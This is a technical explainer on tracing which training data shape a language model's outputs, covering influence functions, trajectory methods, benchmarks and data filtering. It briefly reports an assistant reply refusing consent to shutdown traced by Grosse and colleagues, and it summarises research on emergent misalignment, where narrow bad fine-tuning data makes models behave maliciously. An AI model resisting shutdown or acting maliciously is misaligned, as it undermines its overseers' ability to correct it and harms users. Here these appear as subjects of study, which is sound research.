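Measuring the effect of one page takes a new training run, so ranking a billion pages would take a billion runs. Researchers do retrain small models to check their estimates, but even that takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for this check.

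Random variation between runs makes the effect hard to measure. Suppose the page raises the log-probability of "1931" by 0.01 nats, while changing the random seed typically moves it by 0.2 nats in either direction. With independent seeds, the developers would need about 3,200 pairs of runs to measure the page's average effect with a standard error of 0.005. Using the same seed and the same order of examples in both runs reduces the noise, but the result then applies only to that seed and order.

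### Deriving the influence function

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) use a technique from statistics to estimate a training example's influence without retraining the model. They calculate what would happen if the example counted slightly more in training, rather than deleting it.

Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples, J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Giving a training example z a small extra weight ε changes the objective to J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

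1. At the new minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0.
2. Let Δ be the small move from θ̂ to the new minimum. The gradient of J was zero at θ̂, so after the move it is approximately HΔ. Here H is the *Hessian* of J, the table of its second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes in each direction.
3. Substituting this into the first equation gives HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
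4. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, which moves the parameters by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The last step is to convert the move into a change in the output. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use the log-probability of a completion given its prompt, f(θ) = ln p_θ(y | x, c). Multiplying by its gradient gives

change in f when z is removed ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

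Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇f makes the answer more probable. Training on the page moves them against the gradient ∇L, which lowers the page's loss. If this also makes the answer more probable, the page contributed to the answer. ∇L tends to be large for text that the model still predicts badly, so unusual pages can have a lot of influence.

The inverse Hessian between the two gradients accounts for the rest of the training data. In directions of high curvature, moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on other examples, so removing one page shifts the parameters only slightly. Removing the page can shift them further in flat directions, where the loss on other examples rises slowly.

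Koh and Liang showed why the Hessian matters using a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out of the influence calculation, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise another 7. Including it showed that many of these images were harmful, because they looked so unlike the test image that they made it seem less like a 7 to the model.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also tests the method on a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital. The experiment removed most of the children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many other children. For one such error, each of the four had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential of the roughly 20,000 patients. The problem had not been obvious from the model's coefficients.

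### A regression small enough to check

For example, a model with one parameter predicts y as θx and is trained on the points (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 7) with the loss ½(y − θx)². The best fit is θ = Σxy / Σx² = 28/14 = 2, so the model predicts 8 for a query at x = 4.

To estimate the effect of removing (3, 7), we compute the gradient of its loss, −x(y − θx) = −3 × (7 − 6) = −3. The Hessian is the average of x², or 14/3. The estimated change in θ is (1/3) × (3/14) × (−3) = −0.214. The query's gradient is 4, so the estimated change in the prediction is −0.86. Refitting without the point gives θ = 7/5 = 1.4 and a prediction of 5.6, so the actual change is −2.4.

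| Point removed | Estimated change in the prediction | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.29 | +0.31 |
| (2, 3) | +0.57 | +0.80 |
| (3, 7) | −0.86 | −2.40 |

The estimates have the right signs and the right order, but the one for (3, 7) is only about a third of the true effect because the formula uses a Hessian that still includes the removed point. That point contributes 9 of the 14 units in Σx², so the fit is much easier to move without it. The point (1, 1) contributes only one unit, and its estimate is nearly exact. In a large corpus, a single page usually contributes a tiny share of the curvature, but the error could still be serious for a fact that only one page states.

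### Simplifying the Hessian

The Hessian H of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang used iterative algorithms that calculate H⁻¹∇f without storing H. These algorithms need to run only once per output, after which scoring each training example takes one gradient and one dot product. But each iteration takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and accurate results often require thousands of iterations.

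The simplest alternative is to leave out the Hessian and take the dot product of the two gradients. This treats every direction as equally easy to move in, as in the experiment with the 7s. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients gives their cosine similarity, which stops examples with large gradients from ranking high for every output but no longer estimates the size of an effect.

K-FAC uses an approximate Hessian that ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own smaller Hessian. At each token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two lists of numbers, the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. K-FAC assumes that these lists are statistically independent. The layer's Hessian is then the *Kronecker product* of two small tables, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the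 two tables hold two million numbers instead of the full Hessian's trillion, and inverting them separately inverts the whole product.

EK-FAC keeps the main directions of curvature that K-FAC finds, but remeasures the curvature along each one. Grosse and colleagues adapted it to language models and applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters, up from the previous record of 300 million. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative method and orders of magnitude faster. To save computation, they treated the attention layers as fixed and scored only the influence that passes through the feed-forward layers. This may reduce accuracy, since *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that leaving out attention lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52 on a very small model.

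Even with a fast way to approximate the Hessian, estimating influence still requires the gradients of the training examples. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining itself. To avoid repeating this for every output, Grosse and colleagues compressed the gradients of many outputs to fit in memory together, then compared each training gradient with all of them at once. They also tried searching only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the output, but this filter can miss sequences that are related to the output only in meaning.

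Other methods compress the training gradients so that developers can store them and reuse them for later questions. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for attribution, describes how TRAK and LoGra do this. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it while roughly preserving dot products. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a gradient with 16.8 million entries, and reducing it to 4,096 numbers takes a matrix with 69 billion entries. LoGra uses two smaller matrices to shrink the layer's inputs and output gradients separately, to 64 numbers each. Their product also has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, but the two matrices together have only about 524,000.

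TrackStar combines random compression with an approximate Hessian and rescales the gradients using statistics from the training algorithm. It suits very large corpora but loses some accuracy.

#### What a search can turn up

Grosse and colleagues examined a reply in which an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential training sequence they found was a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal asks its crew to stay. In an 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences only shared short phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For most outputs, the influence was spread over many sequences.

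Influence was surprisingly sensitive to word order. A training sequence had substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. For example, a page that reads "In 1931 the town opened its old bridge" might get a score near zero for an answer that names the bridge before the year.

Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the pretraining data, so they could have missed more influential sequences. They also computed influence scores using the pretrained models, although the shutdown reply came from a fine-tuned assistant.

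### Following the training run

Methods that use a record of the training run do not need to assume that training reached a minimum. TracIn computes the dot product of a training example's gradient and the output's gradient at several saved *checkpoints* of the model, then adds up the results. Each product estimates how much a training step on the example would have changed the output at that checkpoint. TracIn does not calculate how later training affected that change.

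Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, start from a formula that does. Suppose training used z at step s and ended at step T. Leaving z out of that one step, while keeping everything else the same, changes the loss ℓ on a test example by about

η_s ∇ℓ(θ_T)ᵀ [ ∏ₜ (I − ηₜHₜ) ] ∇L(z, θ_s)

The product runs over the steps t after s. Here ηₜ is the *learning rate*, which sets the step size, Hₜ is the Hessian at step t, and I is the identity matrix. Each factor describes how one later step shrinks or redirects the original change. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, the factor is 0.8, and only about 0.001% of the change remains after 50 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, the factor is 0.999, and 95% remains. Later training can therefore quickly erase a page's effect in directions that many other pages affect, while its effect in other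 directions persists.

SOURCE reduces the computation by dividing training into a few segments and treating the Hessian and the gradients as constant within each. MAGIC instead differentiates through the whole training run. A single backward pass gives the exact derivative of an output with respect to each training example's weight.

MAGIC works backwards through training, so it needs the model's earlier states, but storing all of them would take too much space. The original algorithm recomputes most of them. For N training steps, it uses computation proportional to N log N and disk space proportional to log N. *Bergson*, another software library (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), adds a version that uses computation proportional to N and disk space proportional to √N. Even an exact derivative describes only the effect of a small change in an example's weight, so predicting the effect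 of removing the example entirely still requires assuming that the effect is linear as the weight goes from 1 to 0.

#### Where the estimates go wrong

Deng and colleagues divide the errors of trajectory methods into three categories: formulas that don't match the actual training procedure, approximations within the formulas, and hardware effects such as rounding. They found that the hardware errors were small.

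The main mismatch is in the *optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The formula above assumes the simplest rule, which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate. Developers mostly use AdamW, which also carries over part of the previous steps and scales each parameter's step separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW and compared both versions with training reruns that left out one example at one step.

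| Model and learning rate | Correlation, simple rule | Correlation, AdamW version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimizer clearly helps, but a correlation of 0.28 is still poor. Most of the remaining error comes from the straight-line approximation at each step. This error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over later steps. In small image classifiers, the rankings within each batch were almost perfect for examples used near the end of training and worse for earlier ones. A page used early in pretraining the assistant's model is therefore likely to be harder to score than one used at the end of fine-tuning.

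Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts, without retraining, which examples will have large errors. Its predictions correlated with the true errors at 0.83 to 0.89 in the image classifiers. The team did not test models larger than one billion parameters, and their analysis doesn't cover MAGIC.

### Training on the output instead

An influence function estimates how training on a page affects an answer. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse this and measure how training on the answer affects the page. Their method, DABGO, works as follows:

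1. Take ten training steps that make the answer more probable, starting from the finished model.
2. Start from the finished model again, and take ten steps that make the answer less probable.
3. Calculate the loss on each training example under both altered models.
4. Rank the examples by the absolute difference between the two losses.

Suppose the suspect web page has a loss of 2.0 under the first altered model and 2.6 under the second, so its score is 0.6. An unrelated page with losses of 2.31 and 2.30 gets a score of 0.01.

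The reversal works because the influence formula is symmetric. It multiplies two gradients with an inverse Hessian between them, and swapping the answer and the page gives the same result, at least for small changes. DABGO replaces the Hessian with a rough approximation that has one number per parameter. It never computes gradients for individual training examples when scoring, but it has to run two altered models over all the candidate text for every new answer. Stored gradients take less computation when there are thousands of answers to explain. The absolute value also discards the sign, so a page that made the answer less probable can rank as high as one that made it more probable.

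Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on small models that they had trained on Wikipedia abstracts or on books. They took one training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the output changed in either direction. In both collections, the top 20 examples chosen by DABGO caused larger changes than those chosen by TrackStar and two text-retrieval methods. This measure may favour DABGO, which also uses training steps and ignores whether a change is positive or negative. They also ran a better check, in which they removed the top examples and retrained from scratch. Removing DABGO's choices raised the loss on the output more than removing those of the other methods, but this check covered only four outputs from the models trained on books.

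### Objections to the theory

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. But in a large neural network, many different parameter settings fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss stops falling. The Hessian can then have directions of zero curvature, which make it impossible to invert, or directions of negative curvature, along which the estimated parameter change has the wrong sign.

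The usual remedies are to replace the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative curvature, and to add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which is called *damping*. With λ = 0.1, a curvature of 10 becomes 10.1, which barely changes the estimated effect in that direction, but a curvature of 0.01 becomes 0.11, which reduces the estimated effect by a factor of 11. The rest of the data constrains flat directions least, so damping may hide some of the effects that distinguish one page from the others.

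Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each departure from the theory matters. They divided the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from the original random parameters, while the formula describes a change near the finished ones.
- Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
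- Training stopped early, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The algorithm only approximates the inverse Hessian.

The first three accounted for most of the gap in neural networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead accurately estimate how the finished model would change if it had to do worse on one example while its other predictions and its parameters stayed close to their current values. In five networks trained on handwritten digits, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.99 with this change, and of −0.08 to 0.12 with the results of retraining from scratch.

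Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between influence estimates and the measured effects of retraining, for a small network that hadn't reached a minimum. But they started retraining from the trained parameters, which matches what the formula describes more closely than retraining from scratch does.

A developer looking for mislabelled examples can use either the local question that influence functions answer or the question of how a model trained without the example would behave. Someone who has asked a company to delete their data wants to know about a model that never saw it, which the local question doesn't cover. Grosse and colleagues also expect influence functions to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of new mechanisms. One example is induction heads, whose formation Chen and colleagues delayed or suppressed by deleting samples.

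#### Groups of examples

Scores for single examples can also mislead when several examples carry the same information. Adding a second copy of (3, 7) to the regression above changes the prediction at x = 4 to 8.52. Removing one copy then lowers it by 0.52, while removing both lowers it by 2.92, more than five times as much. The influence formula estimates a drop of 0.32 per copy, or 0.64 for both. If a hundred web pages repeat the wrong year, each could have a negligible score even though the model learned the year from them.

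Most methods assume that the effect of a group of training examples is the sum of its members' effects, although Koh and Liang left group effects as an open question. Bae and colleagues found that the error from linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more data.

Summed scores can be accurate in some settings. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on different subsets. MAGIC's summed scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the results, while those of SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar had correlations of 0.39, 0.26 and 0.18. These three methods need less compute, and evidently lost accuracy through their other approximations rather than through adding up the scores. The result comes from a short fine-tuning run, so it is weak evidence about facts that appear thousands of times in pretraining data.

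#### Changing the target to many runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues answer the objection about minima by having the estimate predict the distribution of outputs over many training runs instead of the output of one model. They show that influence functions arise in this setting as a limit of differentiating through the training run, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum.

This justifies using the formula for neural networks, which Koh and Liang's derivation does not. It does not correct the errors from a crude Hessian approximation or make the effects of single examples additive. It is also less relevant to the archivist's complaint, which concerns one particular model. A developer deciding what to put in the next training run may find the distribution more useful, because that run will have a different seed anyway. Averaging scores from several training runs, as Quirke and colleagues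 advise, can also make them more accurate.

### Scale and cost in 2026

Liu and colleagues ran EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters, using four H200 graphics processors and compressed gradients. They processed 5.6 training sequences per second, each 512 tokens long, for four outputs at once. At that speed, covering a trillion tokens would take about 11 years on the same hardware. This estimate is rough because the test used only 512 sequences and included set-up work. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the same calculation gives 67 days.

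They also compared the accuracy and running time of several methods on one B200 processor. Each method scored 512 training sequences for 64 outputs after a training run of only 16 steps. They measured accuracy as the correlation between a method's scores and the results of rerunning the training with one sequence left out.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters): time, accuracy | OLMo 3 (7 billion): time, accuracy |
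|---|---|---|
| AdamW version, 512 gradient entries per layer | 10 seconds, 0.68 | 73 seconds, 0.44 |
| AdamW version, 8,192 entries per layer | 28 seconds, 0.76 | 170 seconds, 0.63 |
| AdamW version, full gradients | 19 minutes, 0.85 | Out of memory |
| EK-FAC, compressed gradients | 15 seconds, 0.70 | 126 seconds, 0.30 |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 17 seconds, 0.66 | 57 minutes, 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 34 seconds, 0.52 | 6 minutes, 0.37 |
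| SOURCE | 14 minutes, 0.77 | Out of disk space |
| MAGIC | 21 minutes, 0.83 | Out of memory |

The AdamW versions with 512 or 8,192 entries average the scores from ten random selections of gradient entries. They recover much of the accuracy of the full calculation in a small fraction of the time. The differences from the GPT-2 results of Quirke and colleagues are large partly because one test removes whole subsets of the data and the other removes a single sequence from a single step.

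MAGIC can handle larger models if the training run changes few parameters. Quirke and colleagues used it on a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning only small added components on 130 million tokens of text chosen to teach the model about biosecurity. When they removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retrained, the loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing random tokens.

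Lack of access often limits the use of these methods more than computation does. All of them require the parameters and the training text, and MAGIC and SOURCE also require intermediate states of the training run. The developers of models like Llama and Qwen published only the final parameters, so outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on fine-tuning they do themselves. An archivist who uses the assistant through a commercial service can't use any of the methods in the table.

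Even with full access, a high score doesn't establish that the model learned the wrong year from that page. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the training data. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a page can score high because it shares another feature with the output, such as the town's name, so researchers also need tests in which they know the right source in advance.

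## Testing influence estimates against known sources

The training texts that most influence a model's answer are often not the ones that state it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues measured how much a text influences an answer separately from whether it states the answer in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and tested it on 5,415 statements such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". They then used TrackStar and several other methods to rank possible source texts for each statement.

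A ranking's support score is one divided by the position of the first text that states the fact, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. Its influence score is the average change in the probability of the right answer after one extra training step on each of the top ten texts, with every step starting from the finished model. Retraining on many subsets of the data to calculate an LDS would have taken too much compute.

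| Method | Support, Wikipedia sentences | Influence, Wikipedia sentences | Support, C4 | Influence, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words, with rare words counting more) | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko (similarity of meaning) | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Sentences listed as stating the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

BM25 and Gecko, which don't use the model, were much better than TrackStar at finding text that states the fact. But the texts TrackStar ranked highest affected the model's answer more than twice as much as BM25's did. They also had a larger effect than sentences that state the fact.

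The influence score may exaggerate this gap. It measures what a finished model would still learn from an extra training step on a text, and the model would learn little from a sentence it has already absorbed. The score also suits TrackStar, because comparing two gradients roughly predicts the effect of one training step.

Small tests can be badly misleading. TRAK's support score was 0.401 with only 300 decoys per fact, but fell to 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

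### What the influential passages contained

For facts that occur 100 to 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. Another 40% matched at least part of a name in it. Some of these gave indirect evidence. For a statement about a man's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which suggests Dutch. For a statement about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different person called Alemayehu. A few passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast listing retrieved for a statement about where Cadillac was formed.

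Passages stating the fact became less common again for the most frequent facts. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns these facts early, so their gradients are small by the end of training.

They also traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of these, at least one of the top ten passages supported the answer, often because the answer was also correct. For example, the model gave Ricky Gervais's job as "actor" when the dataset expected "comedian". Far more of the passages matched only part of the statement, which suggests that the model was guessing from names and common associations. So the archivist could search the whole training corpus for a page that dates the bridge to 1931 and find none.

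The gap between influence and support narrows as models improve. TrackStar's support score rose as model size increased from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and it also rose with more training, so better models seem to depend more on text that states the fact. The gap was still large at 8 billion parameters, and the experiment doesn't show how much it narrows in today's much larger models.

### Removing a property from the corpus

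Chang and colleagues knew which sentences stated a fact, but not whether the model had learned the fact from them. *Under the Influence* (November 2026) adds this check by training models in pairs:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and take the sentences that contain it out of the corpus.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one.
3. Keep only the test items that the full model gets right and the other model gets wrong.
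4. Count how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences have the property. This share is the *precision at 10*.

The score of a training sentence z is its influence on the right version of a test sentence minus its influence on a wrong version:

ΔI(z) = I(z, right) − I(z, wrong)

The subtraction cancels influence from features the two versions share, such as their topic. The archivist could likewise compare a page's influence on "1931" with its influence on "1934".

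The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, or 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The table gives the best precision of three methods (plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC) for the largest models.

| Property | Right and wrong versions | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% |
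| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | the same kind | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. BM25 had 100% precision on reflexive pronouns, presumably because a search for "himself" finds them directly. It did worse than the influence methods on facts, but the subtraction puts it at a disadvantage. The two versions share the word "Paris", so only "France" and "Germany" affect the result, and any sentence about France scores well. BM25 improved substantially when it ranked sentences by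 the correct version alone.

Many of the misses were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts in Wikipedia, 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained both names and 66% contained only one. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Fragments score high because the methods rescale every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

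#### Does a fact have one source?

Removing the sentences about a fact had surprisingly little effect on overall accuracy. The researchers removed sentences that mention both names in a fact, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland", and sentences that mention only one, unless that name was very common. Accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% on 601 facts that Common Corpus covers, and from 20.5% to 17.3% on 3,221 facts that Wikipedia covers.

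These drops of less than 4 points are net changes. By the published figures, the full Common Corpus model knew about 113 of the 601 facts. The other model lost 52 of them but got about 30 new ones right. One reason for such gains is that the removal also takes out competing wrong answers, such as "Warsaw", which competes with "Prague" in a question about the Czech capital. In the Wikipedia pair, the other model lost 261 of about 660 known facts and gained about 158. The other model therefore still knew about 54% of the known facts in the Common Corpus pair and 60% in the Wikipedia pair. Some changes in both directions may be noise, because each experiment used only one pair of models and the two saw their data in different orders.

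If the model still gives a fact after the sentences are removed, none of them was indispensable. The model may have inferred the answer from related text, or learned it from a sentence that the filter missed because it used an unusual name. If the model no longer gives the fact, the removed sentences were necessary as a group, but no one of them was necessarily the source. There may be no single page that explains why the model answers "1931", either because a hundred pages give that year or because the model guessed it from the dates of other bridges.

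The precision figures for facts cover only the 52 and 261 lost facts, for which the removed text probably mattered. They are also strict, because a sentence that mentions only one name counts as a miss, even though the researchers had removed many such sentences as part of the evidence for the fact.

### Invented facts, copies and decoys

Testing with facts that nobody has written down before avoids the problem of missed sentences. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on such facts to build a benchmark called CATT. In one task, each fact describes an invented function that returns the same value for every number, such as f7, which always returns v7. The function and value names are new tokens, so the model can't have seen them before. The other task teaches arbitrary rules for sorting objects,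 such as sending torn luggage to a queue called Cedar.

The researchers varied the number of documents that state each fact, from 1 to 50. The documents included tutorials, test suites and cheat sheets, all worded differently. In some versions they also added *distractors*, which copy the wording of the test question but describe another function. If the question is "The output of f7(67) is", a distractor might read "The output of g7(12) is v7".

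Recall was the share of a fact's N documents that appeared among a method's N highest-ranked documents. For 50 functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero even with one document per fact. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method had recall above 0.32. BM25 did well on both tasks because each fact had distinctive words.

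Some of this apparent failure may be accurate attribution. As with repeated passages in the context, a method that estimates leave-one-out effects should give a low score to each of 50 documents that state the same fact. A distractor could also have a real effect, because it trains the model to write "v7" after the exact wording of the question. CATT counts only documents that state the fact as correct, so it measures whether a method finds factual support, which is not quite the same as influence.

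#### Why cross-entropy hides confident tokens

Yu and colleagues found that two details of the calculation explained much of the poor performance. One is the loss. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a token in a training document. The usual loss, called *cross-entropy*, is −ln p. The alternative uses the log-odds, the same quantity as the logit in ContextCite:

L_CE = −ln p

L_LO = −ln [p / (1 − p)] = −ln p + ln(1 − p)

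Taking gradients with respect to the parameters gives

∇L_CE = −∇p / p

∇L_LO = −∇p / p − ∇p / (1 − p) = −∇p / [p(1 − p)]

and therefore

∇L_CE = (1 − p) ∇L_LO

The two gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy shrinks the gradient of any token the model predicts confidently. Suppose a training page reads "On a windy morning in 1931, the bridge opened", and the trained model gives the year a probability of 0.99 and "windy" a probability of 0.10. The cross-entropy gradient is then 1% of the log-odds gradient for the year and 90% for "windy". As a result, the year contributes less to the page's score as the model learns it better.

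The log-odds gradient doesn't shrink in the same way. Raising the right token's raw score (its value before the model converts scores to probabilities) by a small amount lowers L_LO by the same amount, whatever p is. It lowers cross-entropy by only 1 − p times that amount.

When the model already predicts a page almost perfectly, the page's cross-entropy gradient is small, which correctly indicates that giving the page slightly more weight would barely change the model. But the gradient is a poor guide to where the model first learned the fact. Log-odds scores don't estimate the effect of such a small change in weight, so the case for using them depends on experiments.

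TRAK already uses log-odds in an intermediate step, then multiplies each document's score by one minus its average token probability, which moves the result back towards cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues left out this factor.

#### Averaging only the top tokens

A document's rank also depends on how a method combines token scores. In an invented example, one document has 200 tokens, of which 10 score 0.90 and the other 190 average −0.02. Its overall average is 0.026, so an irrelevant document whose tokens all score 0.03 would rank above it. Averaging only each document's ten highest scores would put the first document ahead, 0.90 to 0.03.

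Yu and colleagues tried both changes with the plain dot product of gradients, on a model trained with 50 documents per function plus distractors:

| Recall | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The two changes together raised average recall across all tasks and settings by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 for the dot product, with four other methods in between. They also changed which words received credit. In the sorting task, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the names of objects, while log-odds gave them to the words for the outcome. Switching the loss moved one relevant document from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12.

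A retraining experiment on real facts gives better evidence that these scores identify causes. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents from an existing dataset, FTRACE-TREX, retrained the model and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. At the largest number of removals, using log-odds as the loss increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Using log-odds and keeping only the top tokens increased the drop from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the dot product. Almost all of the benefit came from log-odds, because also keeping only the top tokens changed the drop by at most six points in either direction.

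The best number of tokens to keep depended on the task, and a developer who doesn't know the right sources has no obvious way to choose it. The experiments also used single-token answers. For the bridge, the developers would have to decide whether to explain "19", "31" or both.

### Filtering the data and training again

Developers often want to trace a general tendency, such as flattery or malice, rather than one answer. Attributing a single reply can lead them to the wrong training examples, because the reply also contains content unrelated to the tendency. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model that recommended violent revenge in a reply that also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions linked the reply to training text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

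Their alternative scores each training example by its effect on a concept inside the model. Let v be a direction in the hidden states that represents the concept, such as "evil", and let a(x) be the hidden state for a test input x. The score of a training example z is

score(z) = ∇[v · a(x)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the influence formula with the output's gradient replaced by the gradient of the concept's strength. Kowal and colleagues also derived two rough approximations that need no gradients. *Projection Difference* measures how much more strongly the concept appears in the training response than in the model's own response to the same prompt. *Vector Filter* uses only the training response. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter.

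The researchers tested the scores on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Half of each of the four datasets was harmless, and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mistaken mathematics or extreme opinions. The researchers removed the highest-scoring examples, fine-tuned again and had another language model rate the resulting models from 0 to 100 for evil. Every method could reduce the rating on at least some datasets, and Concept Influence worked best on all four. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mistaken mathematics, which has little in common with evil conversation.

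The selected examples were also enough to produce the behaviour. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, training on the full dataset gave a rating near 1, while training on only the selected examples gave a rating about ten times higher.

Fine-tuning a Qwen model on all of OpenAssistant, a real conversation dataset, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter, the fastest approximation, ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8. That is a useful reduction in data, but the evil rating was only 1.5 points lower on a 100-point scale.

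Filtering can work much less well outside such tests. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee identified the training examples behind many ordinary habits of OLMo models, removed those examples and retrained the models. Most habits barely changed, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Filtering probably worked better for Kowal and colleagues because they had added a distinct batch of bad examples, whereas a model may learn to use bold type from thousands of unremarkable conversations.

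### Deleting an example or rewriting it

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026) tests whether influential examples are poor targets or whether deletion is a poor way to use them. The main experiments concern questions with no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. For each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the researchers used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage the model to decline such questions and the 2.5% that should most discourage it from declining.

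They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak, unstable effects and sometimes moved the model in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses to decline made all four models decline more often, and rewriting them to answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than the effects of rewriting random examples.

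The researchers repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B, this time with refusals of harmful requests. In the table, "Selected" means the examples that should most encourage refusal, and higher scores mean safer behaviour.

| Change to the training data | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random | WildJailbreak, selected | WildJailbreak, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
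| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.880 | 0.795 |
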